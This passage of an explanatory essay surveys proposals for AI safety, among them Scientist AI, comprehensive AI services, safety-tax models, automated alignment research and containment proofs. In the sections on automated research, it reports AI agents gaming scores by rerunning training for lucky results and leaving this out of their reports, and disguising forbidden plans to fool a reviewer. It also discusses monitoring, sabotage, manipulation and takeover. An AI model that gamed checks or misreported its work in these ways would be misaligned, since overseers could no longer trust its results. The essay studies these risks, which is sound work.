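The other half of the proposal is to subsidise what MacAskill calls "artificial wisdom", meaning AI capabilities that help people respond to rapid technological change. He includes the tools for forecasting, negotiation and moral reasoning on Forethought's earlier list, as well as policy advice and rapid tuition for decision-makers. Ideally, AI would become superhuman in these areas, as it already is in chess and Go, before anyone had more general or dangerous systems. Governments could fund these tools with grants or prizes, or build them through the international project. They could also promise to buy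 access to any AI that reached a certain standard, which would suit tools that currently have few customers.

MacAskill thinks building safer kinds of AI first has several advantages over a blanket ban. Human thinking won't speed up much during a period of very rapid AI progress, but better tools could help decision-makers keep up for longer. Companies outside the project could continue advanced research and profit from it, which would make them more willing to accept the plan. Countries outside it would get many of AI's benefits, so they would have less reason to race and more to lose by upsetting the arrangement. Some capabilities are also good for rivals to have. For example, two hostile countries would both gain if each had AI that could find mutually beneficial treaties.

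He also admits two main risks. The rules might miss a dangerous capability, and others might turn a permitted model into a prohibited one. For example, someone could take a good programming model and train it further on AI research. The extra training might use far fewer operations than the threshold allows, so a rule that covered only large runs would miss it. The problem would be worst for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. MacAskill accepts that these difficulties might be too great. But he thinks getting the helpful capabilities could be worth a small increase in the risk from dangerous ones, partly because the helpful ones would reduce other risks to humanity's survival.

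### Drexler's services instead of one agent

The engineer Eric Drexler has looked for ways to get superintelligent work done without creating a superintelligent agent. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) starts from a situation in which AI can already improve itself rapidly, nobody understands what is inside it, people are determined to use it anyway, and the problem of controlling it has no full solution.

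Drexler suggests separating the ability to learn from knowledge of the world. Engineers would ask the AI to produce the smallest possible system that can still learn well, with size measured by minimum description length, the term behind the initials in the title. A small system has no room for facts it doesn't need. For example, it couldn't store a Chinese vocabulary or work one out from general principles. Drexler argues that specific plans for acting in the outside world would also disappear, because they depend on many facts about that world.

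Engineers would then teach copies of this almost empty learner a controlled selection of knowledge. One copy might learn everything relevant to designing hypersonic aircraft but nothing about politics or human language. After each task, the engineers could restore it from a saved copy so that it kept nothing it had learned during the task. For larger problems, they would connect several specialists and add another to translate between them and the human users.

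Drexler acknowledged that it can be extraordinarily hard to judge what a capable learner could infer from everyday information. The plan also fits poorly with modern language models, which developers train on a vast range of human writing from the start.

Drexler's later work depends less on keeping AI ignorant. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that a system can have broad knowledge of the world and still do a limited task. A translation system may need to know a great deal to translate a novel well, but its job ends when the translation is finished. In Drexler's overall model, which he calls comprehensive AI services, many systems each provide a service, and some of these services develop new ones, so together they could eventually do any task at a superintelligent level.

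Suppose a city wants a bridge. One AI service could propose designs, another could simulate storms, and several competing services could look for faults in the results. The city's engineers would choose a design and decide what to do next. Drexler makes a similar point about AI advisers. If developers reward an adviser for good outcomes, it may learn to manipulate its clients into the choices that earn the reward. Developers can avoid this by training it to estimate the results of each option and leaving the choice to the client.

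Drexler and MacAskill disagree about automated AI research. MacAskill would restrict it before anything else, but in Drexler's model it produces all the other services. Drexler argues that AI can improve AI without any self-improving agent, and that people can guide and monitor the work from outside without slowing it down. Even if Drexler is right about control, MacAskill's concern about speed remains, because perfectly obedient services could still produce new technologies faster than governments could respond. Drexler also lists many risks, including that the services could empower bad actors or help someone build a dangerous agent.

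### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants to change how developers train AI systems because he thinks current methods can create goals that nobody intended. Developers first train a model to imitate human writing, and it may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. They then reward the answers that evaluators like, which can teach the model to flatter or deceive.

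In 2025, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed an alternative called Scientist AI. One part, the world model, would generate theories to explain the available data. Another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Bengio and colleagues suggested using the system to help human scientists, to check the actions of other AI systems, and eventually to research how to build superintelligence safely.

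*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design in detail. Before training, software relabels the data to separate facts from claims. If a company's website states that a drug is safe, the training data would record that the company made this claim on a certain date. The record is true whether or not the drug is safe. The AI, called the Predictor, then has to explain why the company made the claim. The drug's safety is one possible explanation, and the company's wish to sell it is another. Users could therefore ask whether the drug is safe, and not just what someone would say about it.

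For difficult questions, a second component called the Explainer suggests intermediate statements, like the steps of a proof. The Predictor estimates how likely each is to be true and uses the results in its answer. People can read these statements, although Bengio and colleagues accept that the Predictor might also have beliefs that it can't put into words.

The most important rule is that developers never reward the Predictor for what happens as a result of its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this property consequence-invariance. Developers train the Predictor on a fixed set of data. They must not pick the version whose forecasts were most accurate after release, because a version could do well by making its own forecasts come true. They may add later events to the data for a future version, but only as more facts to explain.

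The paper illustrates this with a number that starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. The Predictor's published forecast influences which way it moves. An agent that wanted the number to reach 10 would push it up from below and down from above. A fully consequence-invariant Predictor couldn't do that, because any push on the positive side would have an equal and opposite push on the negative side. But it could still push the number towards zero from both sides. The protection therefore depends on the situation having the right kind of symmetry. A partly trained Predictor is also likely to make some lopsided errors, so the paper requires consequence invariance only of the training process.

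Ordinary software, which people can inspect, would handle any actions. Before releasing an answer, this software would ask the Predictor how likely a specified harm is if it releases the answer and if it withholds it. If *p* is the probability of harm, the log-odds are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The software withholds the answer if

log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld ≥ α

where α is a limit that people choose. If releasing an answer would raise the chance of harm from 1% to 2%, the difference is about 0.70. If it would raise the chance from one in a million to two in a million, the difference is about 0.69. A limit of 0.5 would block both. When harm is unlikely, the rule depends on how many times more likely the answer makes it, so it is cautious about rare catastrophes but may also block useful answers that carry a tiny risk.

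This safeguard fails if the Predictor itself underestimates the harm. The paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces a Predictor that is dangerous in this way:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Randomly initialised Predictors can be grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any of these groups. *C* is the most by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

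Those numbers are invented, and nobody can directly compute the real ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* should be tiny because serious harm would usually require many coordinated errors. In their example, the Predictor checks the messages of a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, and the harm requires the Predictor to misjudge 100 messages to each user. If each error independently had a 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But errors often have a common cause. A single false belief, for instance that a certain kind of flattery is harmless, could produce all of them. The theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent, but the argument that *R* is small is much less persuasive if they are closely linked.

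They argue that *C* should be small because nothing in training rewards dangerous Predictors for being dangerous. Researchers could refute the claim about *R* by finding many dangerous Predictors, but a search that found none wouldn't prove it.

The theorem also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built on the Predictor. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, notes these limits in its statement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

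### Aguirre's three properties

In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued that the greatest danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. He concluded that developers should avoid building AI that is strong in all three, at least until people know how to control it.

This would still allow many useful systems. A self-driving car is autonomous and skilled, but only at driving. A chatbot that answers questions can be general and intelligent with little autonomy. A protein-structure predictor is highly capable in a single field. A system with all three properties could replace people in most kinds of work, and it would also be equipped to act against them. Aguirre proposed limits on the computing power used to train and run AI, along with stricter legal liability for systems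 that combine the three properties.

LawZero divides the problem slightly differently. Its research overview describes agency as a mixture of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the actions available to a system. Scientist AI is meant to have as much intelligence as possible and very little of the other two. Both approaches face the difficulty that these properties come in degrees. A company can also easily add autonomy after training, by connecting a chatbot to tools and letting it keep working without asking for approval, and rules that apply only during training would miss this.

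### What LawZero and others have built

Narrow scientific tools and accurate AI forecasters already exist, but Scientist AI is at a much earlier stage. LawZero, which is developing it, began in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. By July 2026 it had about 40 staff (Patriquin, 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*). Its immediate aim was to build a safeguard that companies could attach to existing models, though it might later develop a complete model of its own.

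In July 2026, LawZero announced that the chip company NVIDIA would donate computing resources for training and evaluating parts of the system. In September, it announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026.

LawZero has also experimented on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. This matters for safety because some training methods cause similar disturbances, so a model might detect that it is in training and behave differently. The experiment did not test Scientist AI, however, and the 2026 safety paper leaves the testing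 of its main assumptions to future work.

Other researchers recommend combining Scientist AI with independent verification and controls on the whole system, so that people don't have to depend on the Predictor alone (*AI Safety*, 2026).

### Would people settle for less than an agent?

The main objection is that agents are more useful than safer kinds of AI. A business that needs a program would rather have an AI system write, test and install it than give advice at every step. A developer that refused to sell agents would lose customers to one that sold them. The performance lost by not building agents is a safety tax, meaning something a developer must give up to keep a system acceptably safe.

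Drexler replies that people want services, and that a general-purpose agent offers no compelling advantage in providing them. Large projects divide into smaller tasks, and he sees human oversight of design work as a source of value rather than an obstacle. That is convincing for designing a bridge, since the city will want to choose between designs anyway, but less so for work that people would happily never look at again, such as updating thousands of files. MacAskill's plan avoids part of the objection because it allows companies to sell agents, as long as the agents can't automate AI research or create other catastrophic dangers.

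People could also assemble an agent from safer parts. Someone could write a short program that sends the forecasting adviser a goal and ten possible actions, carries out the action the adviser rates most likely to achieve the goal, and repeats. The adviser would still only answer questions, but the program and the adviser together would pursue the goal. Drexler warned in 2015 that safe components could form risky systems.

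Bengio now hopes to build agents this way himself. In an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he described software that would send the Predictor a different question at each stage of a task. The software and the Predictor would together form a capable agent, which he believes would be as honest as the Predictor itself. The agent's goals would be written in code that people can inspect, and the Predictor would check each action for harm.

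However, actions that are acceptable individually can together create an unacceptable risk. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and each action raises the log-odds of a catastrophe by 0.1. The safeguard would allow every action, but if the increases add up, 50 actions would raise a one-in-a-million chance to about one in 6,700. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system a total risk budget to spread across its actions, but they leave the safety of such agents to future research.

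Another criticism in the introduction to the interview is that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter, because the most advanced AI is improving so fast and costs so much to match. This is less of a problem for a safeguard on other companies' agents than for a complete rival model, because the safeguard doesn't have to do everything the agents can do. But it still has to understand their actions well enough to recognise the dangerous ones.

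### Choosing a research paradigm early

Safer AI designs may struggle to catch up if they fall behind, which is a reason to support them early. Forethought calls this early support differential paradigm development, where a paradigm is a basic approach to building AI. An early lead can grow because researchers build on existing work. Suppose two approaches are equally promising but one gets better software tools first. More researchers will choose it and improve its tools further, until switching becomes hard even if the other approach would have been safer.

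Forethought thinks an AI paradigm may be safer if it is less likely to create hidden goals, makes safety techniques easier to use, or supports other beneficial applications. For example, it prefers agents built from a language model and surrounding software to agents trained end to end as a single system, because people can more easily see what the separate parts are doing. The systems it prefers are still agents, so someone could favour this paradigm without accepting Bengio's or Aguirre's stricter proposals.

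Supporters of a safer paradigm can work on it themselves and show impressive results, which may attract other researchers. They can also create tests that reward its strengths, such as a benchmark for honesty, or ask governments to subsidise it and tax the alternatives.

Forethought warns that some AI paradigms may win whatever anyone does, and that rich companies often develop the dominant ones, so competing with them could be very expensive. It suggests that the realistic aim may be to fund serious trials of promising new approaches, rather than to keep funding ones that would already have succeeded if they were going to. Scientist AI is now getting such a trial.

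Supporting a new paradigm may also speed up AI as a whole more than supporting a single application would. If Scientist AI proves unusually accurate, other developers could copy its methods and use them in agents without Bengio's safeguards.

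## The case for using advanced AI to build the protections

LawZero's small team is trying to develop a safer design while much larger companies release more capable models every few months. Some people conclude that humans can't finish the safety work in time, whichever kind of AI they start with, so they want AI to take over that work as soon as it can. AI systems already do part of the research that makes AI more capable, and they may soon do most of it. Safety research done at human speed would then fall further behind with each new model.

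Forethought also included automated safety research among its tools. Most of the others, such as forecasters and treaty inspectors, help people respond to dangerous AI. In automated safety research, the most capable models would research how to align their successors. That could multiply the amount of safety work many times over, but people would be relying on systems they don't yet know how to check.

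### Carlsmith's three factors

In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides a society's ability to cope with increasingly capable AI into three factors. Safety progress is the ability to develop more capable AI safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step would be. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it. A company needs risk evaluation to know when to stop, but the evaluation is of little use if the company can't stop.

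AI already helps with safety progress in small ways, for example by reading a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. In future it might do the whole cycle of alignment research: propose a training method, criticise it, run the experiments and interpret the results. Carlsmith considers this the most important use. Another use he includes is making the world harder for an escaped AI system to attack, for example by proving that software is secure, watching for rogue AI activity and speeding up vaccine development.

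To evaluate risks, AI could design and run safety tests, or help assess a developer's written case that a system is safe. It could also help researchers build models with a deliberate flaw to study how the flaw arises and whether their tests detect it. Carlsmith singles out forecasting because forecasts can be scored clearly, which helps both to train the AI and to judge its work.

AI might even help with restraint. It could provide the negotiation and inspection tools on Forethought's list, show a company's leaders what would probably happen if they trained a certain system, or design chips that report how their owners use them.

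Carlsmith describes the problem as a contest between two feedback loops. In the capability loop, better AI does better AI research, which produces better AI. In the safety loop, people direct an AI system they can use safely to improve the three factors, which lets them safely use a more capable system to improve the factors further. The safety loop has to outpace the capability loop or restrain it.

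The best time to do this work would be what he calls the sweet spot, when AI can radically improve the three factors but cannot disempower humanity given the precautions people have taken. Stronger precautions, such as better computer security, would extend the sweet spot to more capable systems. But the sweet spot might not exist, because an AI system able to transform safety research might also be able to take over. Even if it does exist, developers might pass through it too quickly to get much done.

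In a comment on the essay, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that the framework describes how people talk about AI safety better than it describes the problem itself. Safety progress, for example, isn't a single quantity, because developers differ in how capable their systems are and what they can safely build. Humanity's survival depends on all of these developers. Carlsmith replied that he had left out such complications for simplicity. The omission matters because a careful company could spend years using its AI for excellent safety research while a careless one ignored the results.

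### Pachocki's argument from defence

OpenAI is trying to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki writes that the strongest argument he sees for training much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI.

His first concern is computer security. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems, and he expects agents to be able to reach all but the most secure infrastructure. Defenders have a short period to use the best available models to protect critical systems. He expects the dangers to grow after that. Someone could train an agent to do harm, and it might go well beyond what its operator wanted. Other agents might pursue their own goals and use bargaining, trickery or blackmail to get people to help them.

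If such an agent could find and exploit a flaw in a hospital's network within minutes, a human security team that needed a day to respond would act too late, but a defending AI might close the flaw in time. Pachocki concludes that people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new protective measures.

He adds that people must not let this become "an excuse for recklessness", and that racing forward regardless of the risks seems absurd to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. Carlsmith similarly worries that people will use the promise of AI safety work as cover for building dangerous systems.

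The warning is necessary because the argument has no obvious stopping point. If one company trains a stronger model for defence, thieves could steal it or it could turn out to be misaligned, and then everyone else would need an even stronger one. The argument also supports building AI only if it is aligned. Pachocki believes no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, and he reports that one of OpenAI's main monitoring methods is becoming less reliable. He therefore wants to direct automated research towards alignment and monitoring, and to coordinate a slowdown when developers need time to become confident in both.

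### How much safety work each level of AI needs

In *Safety tax functions* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt, who co-wrote Forethought's paper on AI tools, describes the burden as a ratio. He supposes that a dangerous technology with capability *C* needs a level of safety *S* to avert the risk, and he measures both by the total work that goes into them, for example in dollars. The safety tax is *S* / *C*. If people have spent $10 billion on making a technology more capable and it needs $1 billion of safety work, the tax is 10%. The safety tax function shows how this percentage changes as the technology becomes more capable.

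Some problems have a lasting solution. Once builders have fire-resistant materials, they can use them in much larger buildings at little extra cost. But in computer security, each advance in computing gives attackers new ways in, so defenders have to keep working. Many technologies need a large effort to solve the main problem, then a smaller effort that continues forever.

Cotton-Barratt expects most safety tax functions to peak between the early and mature stages of a technology. A powerless technology needs hardly any safety work, and a mature one needs only routine precautions, because researchers have already discovered how to make it safe. In between, people have to do the research to invent the precautions as well as take them.

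He thinks the height of the peak matters most. A tax that never exceeds 0.1% should be fairly easy to bear, but if safety ever needed a thousand times as much work as capability, developers would need extraordinary coordination. A sudden peak is harder to prepare for than a gradual one, especially if one large jump in capability means almost all further work has to go into safety. The duration matters because people may accept a heavy burden for a year but not for twenty. The long-run level matters because competition will eventually push developers to cut any safety work they can avoid.

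Each level of risk that people are willing to accept has its own curve, with a higher tax for a lower risk. When engineers understand a problem well, the curves lie close together, so a little extra spending makes the technology much safer. For AI they may be far apart, because nobody knows how hard the problem is. A 20% tax might be plenty or far too little.

### How AI changes the tax

Better AI, unlike better solar panels, might help people do research and negotiate treaties. Cotton-Barratt's *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024) therefore treats AI as an unusual case, in which earlier systems can raise or lower the safety tax on later ones.

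Suppose, with invented numbers, that safe development needs one fifth as much effective safety work as effective capability work. If humans do all the work, a company with five capability researchers needs one safety researcher, so safety takes one sixth of its effort, or about 17%.

Now suppose AI multiplies what each capability researcher gets done by 10, and what each safety researcher gets done by 4. The five capability researchers do the work of 50, which calls for the safety work of ten. With AI's help, that takes 2.5 people. Safety's share of the effort rises to 2.5 out of 7.5, or 33%. In general,

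safety's share of effort = *c* / (*c* + 5*s*)

where *c* is the multiplier for capability work and *s* the multiplier for safety work.

| How AI helps | Capability multiplier | Safety multiplier | Safety's share of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 1 | 17% |
| Both equally | 10 | 10 | 17% |
| Capability more | 10 | 4 | 33% |
| Safety more | 4 | 10 | 7% |
| Only capability | 10 | 1 | 67% |

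If AI helps only with capability, a company would have to put two thirds of its effort into safety, and few companies would do that voluntarily. If AI helps safety research more than capability research, the required share is 7%, which even a reluctant company might accept. If AI helps both equally, the share is the same as without AI, but everything happens ten times as fast, so people have a tenth of the time to notice a mistake.

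### Where the peak might be

Cotton-Barratt thinks the tax will probably peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. He expects it to be fairly low for systems about as good as humans at research and strategic planning, because they would have few ways to threaten humanity's survival. Such a system would struggle to build up independent power, or to secretly run its own leading AI laboratory, which would need enormous amounts of computing power. It might try to influence a company from within, but the company could look for signs of this and would control the hardware.

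This part of the argument looks weaker than it did in 2024. If Pachocki is right about computer security, a system with ordinary strategic planning ability could still break into most of the world's infrastructure.

Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to fall again before AI becomes strongly superintelligent. By then, moderately superintelligent systems should have worked out much of the theory of aligning and supervising smarter ones. He also thinks it must be possible to design a mind that does much useful, safe thinking with little oversight, even if the first designs need a lot. People should also know more about which approaches are dangerous, which would make it easier to agree on precautions.

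The middle period is also when automation is likely to be most uneven, because AI might be superhuman in some fields and still mediocre in others. Before then, humans do most of the research, so no field can get very far ahead of the others. Later, a strong superintelligence could automate every kind of research, so progress would depend mainly on where people directed it. Safety research could get ahead during the middle period, but Cotton-Barratt sees reasons to expect capability research to be easier to automate early. It is easier to measure, and it probably needs less philosophical competence, by which he means the judgement to recognise which directions are safe.

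In a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, Will Aldred doubted that AI would acquire this judgement in time. He gave a 30% or 40% chance that a superintelligence trying to do what its developers wanted would be philosophically competent if they made no special effort to make it so. He pointed out that OpenAI's o1 model had improved much more in subjects with clear right answers, such as chemistry, than in free-form writing, and philosophy has perhaps the fewest clear answers of any subject. If he is right, the tax might stay high long after AI has become moderately superintelligent.

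Cotton-Barratt replied that he shared Aldred's worry about questions that no evidence could settle, such as what makes something good. But he thought that building a safe successor mainly requires good reasoning about questions that have factual answers people can't yet test. An example is whether an AI system would do something that well-informed people would regard as terrible. Developers could train AI for this kind of reasoning by posing similar problems in small artificial settings where they already know the answers.

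That reply makes a decline in the tax plausible, but it depends on the skill carrying over from the artificial settings to the real question, where nobody can check the answer. Aldred noted that an AI system could be excellent at high-energy physics, where many questions are also hard to test, and still misjudge what people would consider terrible. Cotton-Barratt said he would be more confident in a system that did well in several such fields without being trained in them.

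### How much AI research AI can do

By late 2026, AI had clearly sped up work on its own capabilities but was still poor at doing open-ended research alone. METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined the speed-up at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

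Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone had raised the rate to roughly 1.7 times its earlier level. That is far below the tenfold multiplier in the example above, but the two aren't directly comparable, because doubling the rate of progress may take more than twice the work.

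The estimate is uncertain. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Outsiders also can't check much of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

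OpenAI's figures also show that people still do much of the thinking. More than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, according to Fortune (2026). Researchers rarely handed high-level planning to the agents.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested whether AI could invent a training method by itself (Owen and Bye, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026). The group chose a technique that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. It asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had never seen the paper, to beat a strong existing method. Each agent had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

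Neither model came close to matching the human invention. By a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, but it also slowed training. After adjusting for the slowdown and excluding gains from lucky reruns, the researchers put the figure at 15%, and that improvement seemed to come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, although their records show they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and Sol left them out, so people had to check everything.

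Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in training. They still failed to match it, which suggests that carrying out an idea is also difficult for them. But the experiment used only one human invention, and others might be easier to rediscover.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested a whole research project instead. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when data in tables has changed. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use, and separate credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers graded its work 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

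The agents did all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand hadn't expected this. The agents' judgement was much worse than their engineering. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Both abandoned their ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the basic design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. A second system, built on GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, failed in similar ways on one of the questions.

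The graders may have been harsh, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and they had spent months on their own answers. Two questions are also a small sample. But other tests had similar results. In Prime Intellect's experiments on training a small language model in fewer steps, the best models did much better than the others, but none found a fundamentally new method. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on real tasks from its own work.

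These results fit METR's if much of the progress in AI comes from improving measurable scores rather than from original research. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the most advanced AI development depends on open-ended work. If only a small part does, AI could speed up capabilities a great deal without becoming a good independent scientist.

### How much safety research AI can do

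AI has done well on safety problems where results can be scored. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Fellows Program, addresses ten known alignment failures, including deception, flattery, helping with harmful requests and making claims that a source doesn't support.

For each fault, five AI researchers, all instances of Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each would read earlier studies, propose a training method and write a short paper about it before seeing any results. It would then train a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes and send the model to a separate program for testing. The researchers could see each other's results and build on them.

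A method's score on one test was the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

share achieved = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The program combined three to five such tests by taking the geometric mean of their results, which rewards improvement on all of them. With two tests and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average would be 0.5, but the geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. A method that achieved nothing on one test would score zero overall.

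The leading method for each fault also improved results on a test the AI researchers had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly held in open-ended conversations where another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 experienced human researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. Starting from a human's idea did not improve the AI researchers' results. But the humans couldn't test and revise their proposals, while the winning AI method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence that AI can supply many promising methods for people to refine. That could still be very valuable, since each AI researcher costs about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human.

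The researchers may also have missed some side effects. They rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability, but their tests could reliably detect only large losses. On five of the faults, the winning method passed even though it lowered the model's score for following instructions by 9.5 to 12 points.

In another experiment, they asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 could do this only by creating training data. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on a test of behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is closer to what supporters have in mind, because a weaker system was aligning a stronger one. However, Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on that particular test,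 and nobody checked whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

Wen and colleagues had earlier given AI agents a more abstract version of the same problem, which was to train a strong model using a weaker model's unreliable answers. This setup imitates the position of humans supervising an AI system smarter than they are. According to the summary *AI Agents Beat Humans on Weak-to-Strong Research*, the agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and what the strong model could achieve, while the best human result was 23%. If the weak model scored 60% and the strong one could reach 80%, those results would mean scores of about 79% for the agents and 65% for the humans.

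### Why safety results are harder to grade

In all these successes, a computer could measure improvement, as is normal in capability research. If someone claims that a new method trains a model in half the time, another team can run it and time it. But nobody can safely give a superintelligence the opportunity to seize power just to see whether it would.

Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, experiments on deliberately flawed models, and measurements of a system's internal activity, and then judge how much these reveal about a more capable system in a situation it has never faced. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call such work a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", meaning one without clear criteria for success, on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

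They argue that this could lead to disaster even if the AIs doing the research aren't trying to deceive anyone. Suppose an honest AI system writes a thousand studies that all assume a model which behaves well in short conversations will behave well over months of independent work. Human reviewers who find the assumption natural won't object to it, and more studies of the same kind would only make the developer more confident. The developer could then receive a detailed and persuasive safety assessment, release the model and discover the mistake too late.

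In his next essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith suggests starting with empirical work, which people can check by experiment. AI could test and improve methods for detecting deception or evaluating difficult answers, and people could then use those methods to supervise more conceptual research. One commenter replied that even ordinary science depends heavily on concepts. He had looked up how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemicals and found very different numbers, which someone has to interpret before using them. Safety tests also need interpretation, since two of them may give conflicting results about whether a model is honest.

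Kirgis and colleagues found some evidence that AI can criticise research better than it can produce it. The agent's own AI reviewer never accepted its papers, and it found many of the faults that the human experts later raised, but it listed the fatal ones among many minor complaints. Both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

### Using AI to check AI

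If AI systems produce more safety research than people can read, other AI systems will have to check it. Chen and colleagues used Claude models to do the research, judge the open-ended conversations and look for cheating. Their monitor confirmed cheating on 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, the AI researchers retrained the same model in the hope of a lucky score, as the models in Epoch AI's test had done. In some, they disguised a forbidden plan to mislead the reviewer. The monitor found no cheating behind the methods that Chen and colleagues reported, but they acknowledge that their AI researchers weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

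Adding more checkers may not help much, because their errors, like those of Bengio's Predictor, may have a common cause. If one checker misses 10% of hidden faults, three checkers with the same blind spots will together still miss about 10%.

The problem is worse if the AI systems want power. Carlsmith worries that they could do honest work on capabilities while quietly sabotaging safety research. An AI checker with the same goals could let the sabotage through. He quotes critics who say the plan gets the order wrong, because people must align an AI system before they can rely on it to solve alignment.

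The sweet spot partly answers this, because people wouldn't have to trust an AI system completely if it had no way to take over. They can also keep some of the checking outside AI's control. In the experiment on ten faults, the operating system kept the final test data out of the AI researchers' reach, and each short paper was locked before its author saw any results.

These precautions work best for faults that people already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues point out that AI researchers can't measure their progress on a fault so new or rare that no test exists for it. They also expect the work to slow down, because some serious faults may appear only after an AI system has worked on its own for days, and a 30-minute training run followed by a quick test wouldn't reveal them. Safety research could then keep improving but fall behind capability research, where results come sooner.

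Carlsmith grants that capability research may be inherently easier to automate. He still thinks it would be foolish to give up on AI's help before seriously trying to use it. But he considers restraint extremely important even if that attempt succeeds, and he later wrote an essay about it, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*.

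## The case for stopping or slowing first

Carlsmith wants to restrain AI development mainly to give automated safety research time to work. Others think restraint has to come first, because protective technologies, safer designs and automated research all need more time than competing developers will allow. They disagree about how much time is needed, and some think no amount would be enough.

### Could anyone make a superintelligence safe?

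The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy doubts that people could ever control a superintelligence. In a 2012 paper on confining AI, he suggested letting it answer only yes or no, which would give it less chance to manipulate anyone. He still concluded that people should never release it. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses a theorem to argue that such confinement is impossible.

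They imagine a perfect checker that could take any program and its input and always work out, in a finite time, whether running the program would harm humans. A guard could then run the harmless programs and block the rest. Their proof that no such checker can exist relies on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no single method can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever.

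Take any program *T* and any input *I*, and write a new program with two steps:

1. Run *T* on *I*, sealed off from the outside world.
2. If that ever finishes, do something that harms humans.

The new program does harm only if *T* stops, so a perfect checker for harm would also reveal whether *T* stops. Turing proved that this is impossible in general.

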